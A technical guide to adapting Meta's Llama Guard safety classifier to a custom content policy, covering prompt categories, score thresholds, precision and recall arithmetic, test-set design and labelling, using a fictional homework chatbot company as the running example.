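# Adapting Llama Guard to a Deployer's Own Content Policy

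## What Llama Guard is and which parts of it a deployer can change

Llama Guard is a family of language models from Meta that label the messages in a chatbot conversation as safe or unsafe. It is a guard model, which means it classifies the inputs or outputs of another AI system instead of answering users. Meta publishes the weights, so an organisation can download the model, run it on its own hardware and train it further. That organisation is the deployer, and its policy is the full set of written rules it chooses for what content its product allows. Llama Guard comes with Meta's rules as a plain-text list of hazard categories in the prompt, and a deployer can rewrite that list without changing the model's weights.

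A deployer can place the guard before the chat model, after it, or in both positions. Before the chat model, the guard checks each user message, and the application can reject an unsafe one before the chat model answers. After the chat model, it checks each reply before the user sees it. Meta compares the two positions in its model card for the current version, which NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reproduces. Input filtering stops unsafe content early, while output filtering gives the chat model a chance to handle a bad question well and blocks the reply only if the reply itself is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced the violation rate more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more. Using both requires two classifications for each exchange.

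The first version of Llama Guard was partly a response to the limits of existing moderation tools. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) examined three services built for online comments and posts: the Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation API and Microsoft's Azure content safety API. None distinguished between judging a user's request and judging a chatbot's answer. Each enforced one fixed policy, and customers couldn't retrain the models because they had access only over the internet. Llama Guard's adjustable prompt lets deployers change the policy, and its downloadable weights let them retrain the model.

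### The prompt and the two-line answer

Every classification is a single prompt with four parts.

| Part of the prompt | What it holds | What the deployer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Task and role | An instruction to check for unsafe content in one party's messages | The role: "User" or "Agent" (the chatbot) |
| Category list | Numbered categories of disallowed content, with or without descriptions | Everything: names, descriptions, how many there are |
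| Conversation | One or more turns between user and chatbot | The application fills this in at run time |
| Output format | An instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe", then any violated categories | Usually nothing, since Meta trained the model on this format |

Llama Guard uses the same weights to check user messages and chatbot replies, and the role named in the prompt determines which it checks. Inan and colleagues illustrate the prompt with an exchange in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. With the role set to "User" and only the question in the conversation, the right output is the single word "safe", because asking how to buy a tiger breaks no rule on the list. With the role set to "Agent" and the reply added, the right output is "unsafe", followed on a second line by "O3", the code for Criminal Planning in the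 first version's list.

The current template, on the Llama Guard 4 page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, follows the same plan. To judge a user's message, the deployer must leave out the chatbot's reply. To judge a reply, the deployer includes both, because advice to "steal one" means little unless the user's question shows what "one" is. The template restricts the verdict to the last message from the chosen role, so earlier turns count only as background.

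This template has four placeholders: the role, the categories, the user's message and the model's answer. Deployers write their own rules in the categories placeholder, which is the only one that contains policy.

A classifier that always saw the same six categories in training could memorise them and ignore the text in the slot. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues deleted a random selection of the categories that the content did not violate from some training examples. In others, they deleted every category that the content did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise that "O3" meant crime. This training gives a deployer some reason to expect that deleting a category will stop the model from enforcing it. It gives less reason to expect the model to enforce a category that Meta never trained it on, because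 the deletions only produced subsets of the same six.

### The unsafe score

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. In the first Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens. The whole verdict therefore hangs on the first token, and the probability of "unsafe" in that position serves as a score:

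*unsafe score* = P(first token is "unsafe", given the prompt)

*Llama Guard 3 8B*, a Microsoft catalogue entry that carries Meta's text, describes the same procedure for the third version. The deployer then picks a threshold and treats any content that scores above it as a violation. If a message scores 0.30, the model's written answer will most likely be "safe", but a deployer with a threshold of 0.20 would block it. Using only the written answer amounts to accepting a threshold of about 0.5.

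The threshold is the easiest part to change because it needs no new prompt and no training. However, one score covers the entire list, so lowering the threshold makes the guard stricter on every category, from hate speech to copyright. Inan and colleagues describe running the guard once per category, with only that category in the prompt, and taking the score from the first token. Each category can then have its own threshold, but a list of fourteen categories needs fourteen runs per message. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the content breaks the policy. A deployer can use labelled examples to check whether the scores match real frequencies.

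### Versions and default categories

The first version, from December 2023, had six categories: Violence and Hate, Sexual Content, Criminal Planning, Guns and Illegal Weapons, Regulated or Controlled Substances, and Self-Harm. Meta trained it from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three sizes, mainly to keep running costs down. The default prompt, as Meta documents it, lists what the chatbot "should not" do and what it "can" do in each category. Under Sexual Content, for instance, the chatbot should not engage in erotic conversation but can give guidance on sexual health.

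Llama Guard 2 replaced this home-made list with one that follows the MLCommons taxonomy, a hazard list from an industry consortium. Meta (2024) released the model under the Llama 3 licence of April 2024. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* lists eleven categories, several of which had no equivalent in the first version, including Privacy, Intellectual Property and Specialized Advice. The category descriptions now state only what AI models should not create, without the earlier "can" lines.

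The third version came in three sizes. The 8B model covers eight languages and adds the categories Defamation, Elections and Code Interpreter Abuse (attempts to misuse a chatbot's ability to run code). PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* dates the model's licence to July 2024. Two more models followed with Llama 3.2. One is small enough for phones and similar devices, and Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* lists 13 categories for it. The other takes an image along with the text. The Llama Guard 3 page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* directs users who need the Code Interpreter Abuse category to the 8B model.

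Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025. It handles text and several images at once. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout has one shared block of weights that processes every token and sixteen blocks that each process only some tokens. Meta removed the sixteen, kept the shared block, and trained the resulting model as a classifier.

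| Version | Release | Base model | Parameters | Default categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 6 (O1–O6) |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 11 (S1–S11) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 14 (S1–S14) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | with Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 13 (S1–S13) |
| Llama Guard 3 11B-Vision | with Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 11B-Vision | 11 billion | 13 (S1–S13) |
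| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | 12 billion | 14 (S1–S14) |

Llama Guard 4 is still the current version in December 2026, so a deployer who starts today is adapting a model about nineteen months old. Meta has shifted its attention to a newer family of models called Muse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the open-weight Muse model that Meta released in August 2026, but no new Llama Guard has appeared alongside it. The navigation menu around Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* already includes the Muse models and still lists Llama Guard 4 as the guard model.

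The fourteen current categories are Violent Crimes, Non-Violent Crimes, Sex-Related Crimes, Child Sexual Exploitation, Defamation, Specialized Advice, Privacy, Intellectual Property, Indiscriminate Weapons, Hate, Suicide and Self-Harm, Sexual Content, Elections, and Code Interpreter Abuse. Meta's model card and prompt template define some of them differently. The model card defines Sexual Content as responses that contain erotica, while the template also includes depictions of nude adults. For Specialized Advice, only the card mentions telling people that dangerous activities or objects are safe. These differences are small, but definitions like these serve as the model's instructions, so a deployer who copies "the default" should know which document it comes from.

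### Why one default list cannot suit every deployer

Meta never presented its categories as universal. Inan and colleagues called theirs a sample taxonomy because the industry had no single standard. In the card for version 4, Meta recommends the model as a baseline for "generic use cases", a description that doesn't fit most products.

A medical information service's chatbot has to discuss genitals, contraception and drug doses. The default Specialized Advice category forbids specialised medical advice, which, read literally, includes a correct and careful answer about a dose. The template's ban on depictions of nude adults could also cover an anatomical description. The service needs to delete or narrow the Specialized Advice category and add an exception to the nudity ban.

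The default hazard list can be both too lax and too strict for a bank. The bank may want its assistant to say nothing about competitors' products, but no hazard list has a category for that, because recommending another bank's mortgage harms only the bank. The Specialized Advice category also forbids specialised financial advice, which may be what the assistant is for. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems.

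A deployer may agree with Meta on a category but disagree about what violates it. Under the first version's guidelines, a reply to someone who hints at self-harm is a violation if it does not point to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. That rule is defensible for a general assistant, but a crisis charity whose counsellors keep people talking would probably reject it. The same guidelines count alcohol and tobacco as controlled substances and forbid encouraging their use, which would be unworkable for a wine merchant. Inan and colleagues use a taxonomy to name the risks and guidelines to set the boundary within each, so two organisations can use the same category names and still disagree about a large share of borderline cases.

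A new category list can't supply the facts that Llama Guard may need to judge content about defamation, intellectual property or elections, such as whether a claim about a living person is true or when the polls close. Meta advises more complex systems for products where these hazards matter a great deal. Attacks on the chatbot also need a separate tool, and Meta offers Llama Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier, to detect messages that try to override a model's instructions. Meta warns that such attacks may also work on Llama Guard itself.

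### Three ways to adapt the model

Zero-shot adaptation changes the category names, or both the names and descriptions, in the prompt. It uses no examples or training, and a deployer can do it in an afternoon. Few-shot adaptation adds labelled examples to the prompt; Inan and colleagues used two to four per category. They included both unsafe and safe examples, and the safe ones were hard negatives, meaning allowed content that closely resembles a violation. The model's weights don't change, so the examples have an effect only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the deployer's own labelled conversations. The deployer can update all the model's weights, or keep them fixed and train a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of added weights. Inan and colleagues reported gains from all three methods, but each takes more work than the one before. Zero-shot adaptation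 requires writing rules, few-shot adaptation adds choosing examples, and fine-tuning adds labelling data and running a training job.

### Measuring whether a change has helped

A small example can illustrate the four measures that recur in the literature on these methods. Suppose four of ten messages violate the policy. Llama Guard gives those four unsafe scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, and gives the six allowed messages 0.80, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

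At a threshold of 0.5 the guard flags five messages, and three of them are real violations. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real violations, is 3/5, or 0.60. Recall, the share of real violations that the guard flags, is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

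| Threshold | Flagged | Real violations among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The top two rows have the same F1 but would work very differently in practice. At 0.85, the guard raises no false alarms but misses half the violations. At 0.50, it misses one violation in four, and two of its five alarms are false. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a children's education service and a crime-fiction website would both have reason to weight them unequally.

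AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not depend on a single threshold, because the curve plots precision against recall across all thresholds. A common way to estimate it is to rank the messages from highest score to lowest, compute the precision at each real violation, and average the results. Here those precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, which average about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share of violations in the data, which is 0.4 in this case. AUPRCs are therefore not comparable between test sets where violations are common and test sets where they are rare. AUPRC is useful for comparing two versions of a guard before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it does not describe what users will experience at the threshold the deployer picks.

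On their own test set, Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC for Llama Guard of 0.945 on user messages and 0.953 on replies. At a threshold of 0.5, its precision on user messages was 0.880 and its recall was 0.864. GPT-4, prompted to do the same task, caught more violations (recall 0.947) but raised more false alarms (precision 0.717). They could not compute an AUPRC for GPT-4 because it did not output probabilities.

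Those numbers are good, but the test data closely resembled the training data. Both came from examples labelled by Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for harmful behaviour), with a random quarter used for testing and the rest for training. Single categories also did worse than the total, with a precision of 0.638 for Sexual Content. Part of that drop comes from stricter scoring, since a category-by-category test counts a violation of some other category as a false alarm. Some categories also had very few examples. Only 89 of the 13,997 labelled user messages concerned self-harm, which leaves about two dozen for testing.

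Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 look much lower. On Meta's own English test data and categories, the model caught 69% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, with an F1 of 61%. It improves on Llama Guard 3 by 4 points of recall and 8 of F1, and its false alarm rate is 3 points lower. The test set, the policy and the averaging (thirteen categories, equally weighted) all differ from those used in 2023, so the lower figures do not show a decline. Meta left rival guard models out of the comparison because they typically follow other policies. A deployer with its own policy also departs from Meta's, so it needs its own labelled test set to find out how well the model enforces that policy.

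## Turning a policy into categories and a test set

Before editing the prompt, a deployer has to write down its policy, identify where it differs from Meta's default list, and gather labelled messages to test whether an edit helps. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) advises developers to base the policy on the product's purpose, its audience and the laws of the sector and region, because the policy determines what data they need and how people should label it.

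Fernhill, a fictional company used here as an example, sells schools a homework chatbot for pupils aged 11 to 16. It plans to run Llama Guard 4 on both the pupils' messages and the chatbot's replies.

### Five kinds of difference

Fernhill should compare definitions as well as category names. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current MLCommons standard, which accepts medical, legal or financial advice if the reply carries a disclaimer. Meta's Llama Guard 4 template follows the MLCommons taxonomy but forbids such advice even with a disclaimer. *Shieldstral* (2026) compares two safety taxonomies that cover much the same harms. Most of their broad classes have a loose counterpart in the other taxonomy, but none of their finest categories match one to one.

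A quick check is to look for a message that one policy allows and the other forbids. If nobody can think of one, the two rules probably differ only in wording. Fernhill finds five real differences, one of each kind.

| Kind of difference | Meta's default | Fernhill's rule | A message whose label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a category | Code Interpreter Abuse | No rule, since the chatbot cannot run code | A request to run a program that would crash the server |
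| Narrow a category | Hate includes content that perpetuates negative stereotypes | Quoting propaganda to teach history is allowed | A reply explaining the caricatures on a Nazi poster |
| Widen a category | Self-Harm covers intentional self-harm | It also covers encouraging smoking, vaping and dangerous dares | A reply recommending a vape flavour |
| Add a new harm | None | Bullying: mocking a particular pupil | A rhyme about a classmate's haircut |
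| Add a business rule | None | The chatbot must not write work that a pupil will hand in | A finished essay on *Macbeth* |

Dropping a category takes the least work, but some categories are safer to drop than others. Ghosh and colleagues let implementers switch off only two of their twelve hazards, Sexual Content and Specialized Advice, which are harmless in some products. They intend the other ten as a minimum for everyone. Code Interpreter Abuse is Meta's own addition, so Fernhill can drop it without going below that minimum. Some of the content it covers will still violate other categories. A request for malware, for example, remains a Non-Violent Crime.

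To narrow a category, a deployer has to write down the exception. The MLCommons labelling guidance exempts educational discussion of hateful views, but Meta's template does not include this exemption. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness explanations but refuse diagnoses. A guard trained on a stricter rule may flag both.

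The MLCommons definitions also show why Fernhill has to widen one category and add another. They allow replies that encourage smoking or extreme sports, because self-harm is not the aim of either. They also allow content that demeans people for reasons other than sensitive personal characteristics, so a reply mocking a classmate's haircut would be allowed.

The homework rule is the most awkward of the five because the template tells the model to check for "unsafe content", and a finished essay endangers nobody. The rule also depends on whether the pupil will hand the essay in, which the guard cannot detect. Fernhill needs to restate the rule using only what appears in the conversation, such as "a complete answer to a question the pupil has described as set work". It must also decide who can break the rule. A reply containing the essay is a violation, but a pupil who asks for one may only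 need a polite redirection.

### Building the test set

The test set needs violations to measure recall and ordinary content to measure how often the guard wrongly flags everyday messages. It also needs hard negatives, which are acceptable messages that resemble violations, to test whether the guard can distinguish the two. Without them, a guard that flagged every message containing the word "kill" could score well on a mixture of death threats and small talk.

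Meta gives two good examples for a policy against helping with scams: a question about how a Ponzi scheme works and one about protecting oneself from identity theft. Fernhill's equivalents include a pupil who reports being called names and a reply that corrects an essay the pupil wrote. *RealHarm* (2025) also included safe conversations when it tested ten moderation systems on real failures of chatbot products, so that it could count false alarms as well as detections.

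Fernhill has fifteen categories after dropping one default and adding two of its own. The four that are new or changed deserve most of the effort.

| Messages | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the four new or changed categories | 400 (100 each) | Pilot logs, and teachers who write in pupils' style |
| Hard negatives for those four | 400 (100 each) | Pilot logs, and teachers |
| Violations of the eleven unchanged categories | 275 (25 each) | Public test sets, relabelled under Fernhill's policy |
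| Messages that break only the dropped category | 25 | Staff |
| Ordinary content | 1,000 | A random sample of pilot traffic |

Fernhill should take legal advice before it collects or writes any examples for the Child Sexual Exploitation category. The ordinary messages have to be a random sample, because messages picked as typical will leave out the strange but innocent ones that cause false alarms.

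Fernhill uses a random half of each row for development, which means trying out wordings and choosing a threshold. It leaves the other half untouched until the end, because a score measured on the same messages used to tune the guard would be too high.

Another test checks whether the guard follows the new text at all. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image guards, pairs one image with two policies that require opposite answers and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. Fernhill can do this with text by labelling each message in its changed categories twice, once under Meta's rules and once under its own, and running the guard with each list. A guard that relies on memorised rules gives the same answer both times and fails every pair whose labels differ.

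### Labelling and agreement

Ghosh and colleagues had three people label each item and took the majority label. Doing the same for Fernhill's 2,100 messages would require 6,300 labels, or about 52 hours of work at half a minute each. The labellers should include people who know the subject, which for Fernhill means teachers and the staff responsible for child protection.

Labellers also need written instructions for the cases the policy leaves open. The MLCommons guidance tells them to set aside their personal views, to assume benign intent when a message is truly ambiguous, and to judge the reply instead of the request. It also allows characters in a story to say things the chatbot may not. Each instruction is a policy choice, and Fernhill might reverse the one on stories, since a story in which everybody laughs at a named classmate is still bullying.

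The usual measure of agreement between labellers is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers judge 200 messages. They both mark 30 as violations and 150 as allowed, and they disagree on the other 20, with each labeller marking ten of those as violations. Observed agreement is 180/200, or 0.90. Each labeller marks 20% of all the messages as violations, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Raw agreement is higher mainly because most messages are allowed, and people agree easily on those.

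Variants of kappa handle three or more labellers. Suleymanov and colleagues reported 0.786 for three people who applied the MLCommons policy to chatbot replies, a reasonable benchmark for a detailed published policy. Fernhill should calculate kappa separately for each category. If its labellers reach 0.8 on Hate and 0.4 on the homework rule, the homework rule needs rewriting. Until then, the guard's low scores in that category may be due to inconsistent labels as much as to its own mistakes. Even the MLCommons team listed clearer guidelines and more frequent meetings with its labellers among the improvements it still needed.

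### How sample size limits a score

Recall measured on a small test category is imprecise. On the 2023 Llama Guard test set, Inan and colleagues reported a recall of 0.885 for self-harm messages, which is consistent with catching 23 out of 26. The 95% confidence interval for 23 out of 26 is about 71% to 96%. GPT-4 scored 1.000 on the same category, so the two models differed by about three messages.

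For recall near 80%, the margin of error is roughly ±16 percentage points with 25 violations, ±11 with 50, ±8 with 100 and ±4 with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many violations. Fernhill's held-out half has 50 violations for each changed category, which is enough to distinguish a recall of 50% from one of 80%, but not 75% from 80%.

Comparing two prompts on the same messages is more sensitive, because only the messages where they disagree count. Suppose a new wording corrects 12 errors and introduces 4. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The new wording is probably better, but Fernhill would need more messages to be confident.

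### Three ways to score categories

Guards report their results in different forms, and Inan and colleagues used three methods to put them on a common footing.

Taking the maximum over categories suits a service that returns one score per category. The highest becomes the overall score:

*overall score* = max(score for category 1, …, score for category n)

If a rhyme about a classmate scores 0.35 for Bullying and 0.72 for Hate, its overall score is 0.72. At a threshold of 0.5 this counts as a catch, even though the higher score is for the wrong category. That is acceptable if Fernhill blocks every violation the same way, but not if Bullying alerts go to a form tutor and Hate alerts go to the head teacher. False alarms also accumulate across categories. Fifteen separate checks that each wrongly flag 1% of allowed messages would together flag about 14% of them if their errors were independent.

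To score a single category with the 1-vs-all method, a deployer can run the guard with only that category in the prompt and count everything else as a negative, including violations of other categories. The 1-vs-benign method removes those violations from the test, leaving only allowed content as negatives.

The choice of method can change precision a lot. Suppose Fernhill tests Bullying, and the guard flags 16 of 20 bullying messages, 12 of 20 hateful ones and 4 of 100 allowed ones. Recall is 80% under either method. Precision is 16/32, or 50%, under 1-vs-all, but 16/20, or 80%, under 1-vs-benign, which doesn't count the 12 flagged hateful messages as false positives.

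Inan and colleagues warn that 1-vs-benign can overstate performance because it may remove hard negatives. They used it for the rival services, whose fixed categories did not map onto the test's categories, but used the stricter 1-vs-all for Llama Guard. Their comparison by category therefore favored the rivals. A deployer reading someone else's figures should check which method produced them, and 1-vs-all is the better choice for the deployer's own tests.

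### Why another policy's test set misleads

Public test sets are free and already labelled, but the labels follow someone else's policy. If 15% of a set's labels were wrong under Fernhill's policy, a guard that enforced Fernhill's policy perfectly would score 85%. A guard that enforced the original policy perfectly would score 100%, so Fernhill would pick the wrong guard if it chose by score.

Translating labels between the two lists does not fully solve this, because the categories rarely match exactly. Suleymanov and colleagues found disputed labels even on ordinary hazards. In JailJudge, a public test set, a reply explaining how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs is labeled "safe". They judged that it violates the MLCommons policy. A guard that flags this reply is marked wrong on JailJudge, even though many deployers would want it flagged.

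*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and evaluated the Llama Guard models within a single policy, so their published scores do not show how well the models adapt to a changed policy.

Even when policies match, a model's score on one set of messages may not carry over to another. The model card that Microsoft hosts reports an F1 of 0.939 for Llama Guard 3 on English replies in Meta's own test, under the MLCommons taxonomy. Suleymanov and colleagues also labelled replies under an MLCommons policy, but the same model's F1 was 0.600 on their replies, which came from sets built around attack methods, most of them designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Fernhill's pupils will write differently again, so the ordinary half of its test set has to come from its own pilot.

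### Setting the threshold

A false-alarm rate that seems low in a test can produce far more false alarms than correct ones when few messages break the rules. Suppose Fernhill's system handles 10,000 messages a day, 1% of which are violations, and the guard has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of allowed messages. It catches 80 of the 100 violations but also flags 495 of the 9,900 allowed messages. Precision is 80/575, or about 14%, so roughly six alarms in seven are false.

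The general formula, with π for the share of messages that are violations, is:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

| Share of violations | Catches per 10,000 messages | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The guard is the same in every row. About a third of Fernhill's test messages are violations, so the guard's precision on the test set will be much higher than its precision in use. Fernhill should instead measure recall on the violations and the false-alarm rate on the ordinary messages, then put both into the formula with its own estimate of π. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the same advice. At a 1% share of synthetic images, its ensemble of detectors had a precision of 13%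 and a single detector had 57%, because the ensemble raised false alarms 9.4 times as often.

The model card that NVIDIA reproduces gives average rates for Llama Guard 4 of 69% recall and 11% false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 messages were violations, those rates would give 69 catches and 1,089 false alarms, a precision of 6%. Homework questions are probably easier to recognise as safe than the replies in Meta's test, so Fernhill may do much better, but it would need to test on its own ordinary messages to find out.

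Choosing a threshold also requires a judgement about costs. *Safety-Flag* (2026) expresses the expected cost per message as:

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is the cost of a missed violation relative to a false alarm. Suppose that raising the threshold cuts Fernhill's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% but also lowers recall from 80% to 60%. Per 10,000 messages, the lower threshold catches 20 more violations and raises 396 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if λ is at least 396/20, or about 20. That seems reasonable for encouragement to self-harm but too high for a finished essay, so Fernhill needs separate thresholds, and therefore separate runs, for at least those two categories. The same arithmetic can change which model is best. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost when harmful content was rare, while Qwen2.5-32B did best under most other conditions.

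A deployer that finds λ hard to estimate can start from the number of false alarms it can tolerate. If Fernhill can accept about 100 a day, it needs a false-alarm rate of 1%. It scores the 500 ordinary messages in the development half and sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score, so that five messages fall above it. Five messages are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the threshold also flags five of the 500 held-out messages, the true rate could still be from about 0.4% to 2.3%. Ordinary messages are easy to collect and quick to label, so Fernhill should expand this part of the test set first.

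*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard whose scores were almost all at one extreme or the other, which left no useful range of thresholds for meeting a strict false-alarm limit. When scores are more spread out, a deployer can set two thresholds and send messages that score between them to a person or a stronger model. In the same study, a guard for text and images lowered its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5% by declining to judge the half of cases it was least confident about. Fernhill could not afford to have people review half its traffic, but it could send a narrow band of Self-Harm scores to staff.

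### When to move from prompt edits to training

A poor score alone does not justify training. If the labellers disagree with each other, the model will learn their inconsistencies. If the guard ranks violations above allowed messages but flags too many or too few, changing the threshold will correct this without training.

Training becomes reasonable when the labels are reliable and no threshold meets the deployer's requirements, even after several rewordings and some worked examples in the prompt. Suppose Fernhill needs 80% recall on the homework rule with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. At the threshold that meets the false-alarm limit, its best prompt catches 26 of the 50 held-out violations. The 95% interval for recall is about 39% to 65%, so chance in the sample is unlikely to explain the shortfall. If the guard gives the same answers under Meta's list and Fernhill's in the paired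 test, further rewording is unlikely to help.

Fernhill should read the missed messages before it pays for a training run. If classifying most of them correctly requires facts outside the conversation, such as whether a rumour about a teacher is true, neither more labelled examples nor a new category list will supply those facts.

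## Editing the category list in the prompt

Fernhill knows where its policy differs from Meta's default list and has a test set to check whether an edit helps. The text of the category list is the easiest thing to edit. Anyone who can write a clear rule can do it, and a bad attempt wastes only a few minutes. How closely the guard follows the new text seems to depend a good deal on how much it resembles the rules Meta trained the guard on.

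### The procedure

Meta publishes the Llama Guard 4 list in two forms, one with category names only and one with a description under each name. Fernhill needs the form with descriptions because four of its five changes affect what a category covers.

1. Copy the full prompt template for the version in use, including the descriptions.
2. Delete the name and description of any category the policy doesn't need. For Fernhill this is Code Interpreter Abuse.
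3. Rewrite the description of any category whose boundary differs. For Fernhill these are Hate and Self-Harm.
4. Add each new category in the same format: a code, a colon, a short name and a full stop, then the description on the next line.
5. Give every category its own code, and update the table that the application uses to turn codes into names.
6. Leave the task line, the conversation markers and the output instructions alone.
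7. Run the old and new lists on the development half of the test set, and record the label, the category codes and the unsafe score for each message.

Fernhill's new and changed entries might look like this, with Meta's own text left out:

```
S10: Hate.
[Meta's description]
AI models can quote or describe hateful material to explain
history or literature, if they do not endorse it.

S11: Self-Harm.
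[Meta's description]
AI models should not encourage smoking, vaping or dangerous dares.

S14: Bullying.
AI models should not mock, insult or spread rumours about a
particular pupil. Examples include:
- Cruel nicknames
- Rhymes that ridicule a classmate's appearance
AI models can help a pupil who reports bullying.

S15: Set Work.
AI models should not write a complete answer to a question that
the pupil has described as set work. Examples include:
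- A finished essay
- Solutions to a whole worksheet
AI models can explain a method, give hints and correct a pupil's work.
```

The lines that begin "AI models can" may not work, because Meta dropped such lines from its descriptions after the first version and Llama Guard 4 may have had little training on exceptions. The hard negatives in Fernhill's test set will show whether the exceptions work. If the guard still flags the history lesson about a Nazi poster, Fernhill can narrow the prohibition to content that "endorses or promotes" hatred.

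Vaping doesn't fit well under the name Self-Harm. If the guard relies more on the name than on the description, the added sentence will have little effect. Fernhill can test moving smoking, vaping and dares into a separate category instead.

The Set Work rule applies only to the chatbot's replies, because Fernhill wants to redirect a pupil who asks for an essay, not block the message. Fernhill should therefore keep one category list for pupils' messages and another for the chatbot's replies, and include Set Work only in the second. Meta uses the same descriptions for both roles, even though "AI models should not create" is a strange way to phrase a rule about what a pupil types.

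The special markers that open and close each turn in the template differ between Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, so a prompt written for one needs new markers for the other. Meta's text has small errors. On the pages for both versions, the Indiscriminate Weapons description starts with "I models" instead of "AI models". Fernhill can correct this, but it should then use the corrected text in every comparison, so that any difference in scores comes from the rule it is testing.

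### Codes and output format

The codes matter more to the application than to the policy. Meta renumbered the categories between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, so S5 changed from Specialized Advice to Defamation. An application that keeps its old lookup table after an upgrade will send defamation warnings to whoever handles specialized advice. Fernhill creates the same problem when it assigns S14 to Bullying, because any standard table will translate that code as Code Interpreter Abuse. It is safest to store the categories once and generate both the prompt and the lookup table from that record.

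Meta trained Llama Guard to write a verdict and a list of short codes, so using codes that explain themselves, such as "BULLY", or asking for a sentence of explanation probably won't work well. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 1B, in a copy hosted by Hugging Face, describes a compressed version whose output layer keeps only 20 of about 128,000 tokens. These include "safe", "unsafe", the letter S and digits, so that version can't write "BULLY" whatever the prompt asks for.

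### Reading the score as well as the label

Before relying on the unsafe score, a developer should check that the model's first output token is the verdict. Depending on how the prompt ends, the model may write a line break first, in which case the score has to come from the next position.

Scores can reveal an improvement that doesn't change the labels. If a new wording raises the scores of bullying messages from 0.05 to 0.40, they are all still labeled "safe", and a developer who looks only at labels will conclude that the edit did nothing. But if the scores of allowed messages stay near 0.05, the edit has worked, and the developer only needs to lower the threshold. An edit can also change some labels to "unsafe" by raising every score, without making the model any better at separating violations from allowed messages.

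A new rule should also run alone at first, because with all fifteen categories present, a high score on a cruel rhyme might come from Hate rather than Bullying. The codes on the second line of the output help to separate the two, but they appear only when the verdict is "unsafe".

### Template arguments

Developers who run Llama Guard through Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, don't have to assemble the prompt by hand. The library keeps a chat template with each model and fills it in when the developer calls a function named `apply_chat_template`. The card for Llama Guard 3 1B documents two arguments that change the list. The argument `categories` supplies a new one:

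```python
prompt = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    conversation,
    categories={
        "S1": "Bullying.\nAI models should not mock a particular pupil.",
        "S2": "Set Work.\nAI models should not complete a pupil's set work.",
    },
    tokenize=False,
)
print(prompt)
```

The argument `excluded_category_keys` keeps the default list and leaves out the entries that the developer names:

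```python
prompt = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    conversation,
    excluded_category_keys=["S6"],
    tokenize=False,
)
print(prompt)
```

The custom categories replace the defaults. The first example would leave Fernhill with no rule about violence, self-harm or sexual content, so Fernhill has to pass its thirteen remaining default categories along with the two new ones. The example on the card gives only a name for each category, but the value is ordinary text, so a description can follow the name, as it does here.

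The published examples for Llama Guard 4 only cover excluding categories. When Meta released the model, Hugging Face (2025) asked it "how do I make a bomb?" and it answered "unsafe" with the code S9, Indiscriminate Weapons. It answered "safe" when Hugging Face excluded S9, S2 and S1. According to the post, this is because the template leaves excluded categories out of the prompt, which is the same as deleting them by hand.

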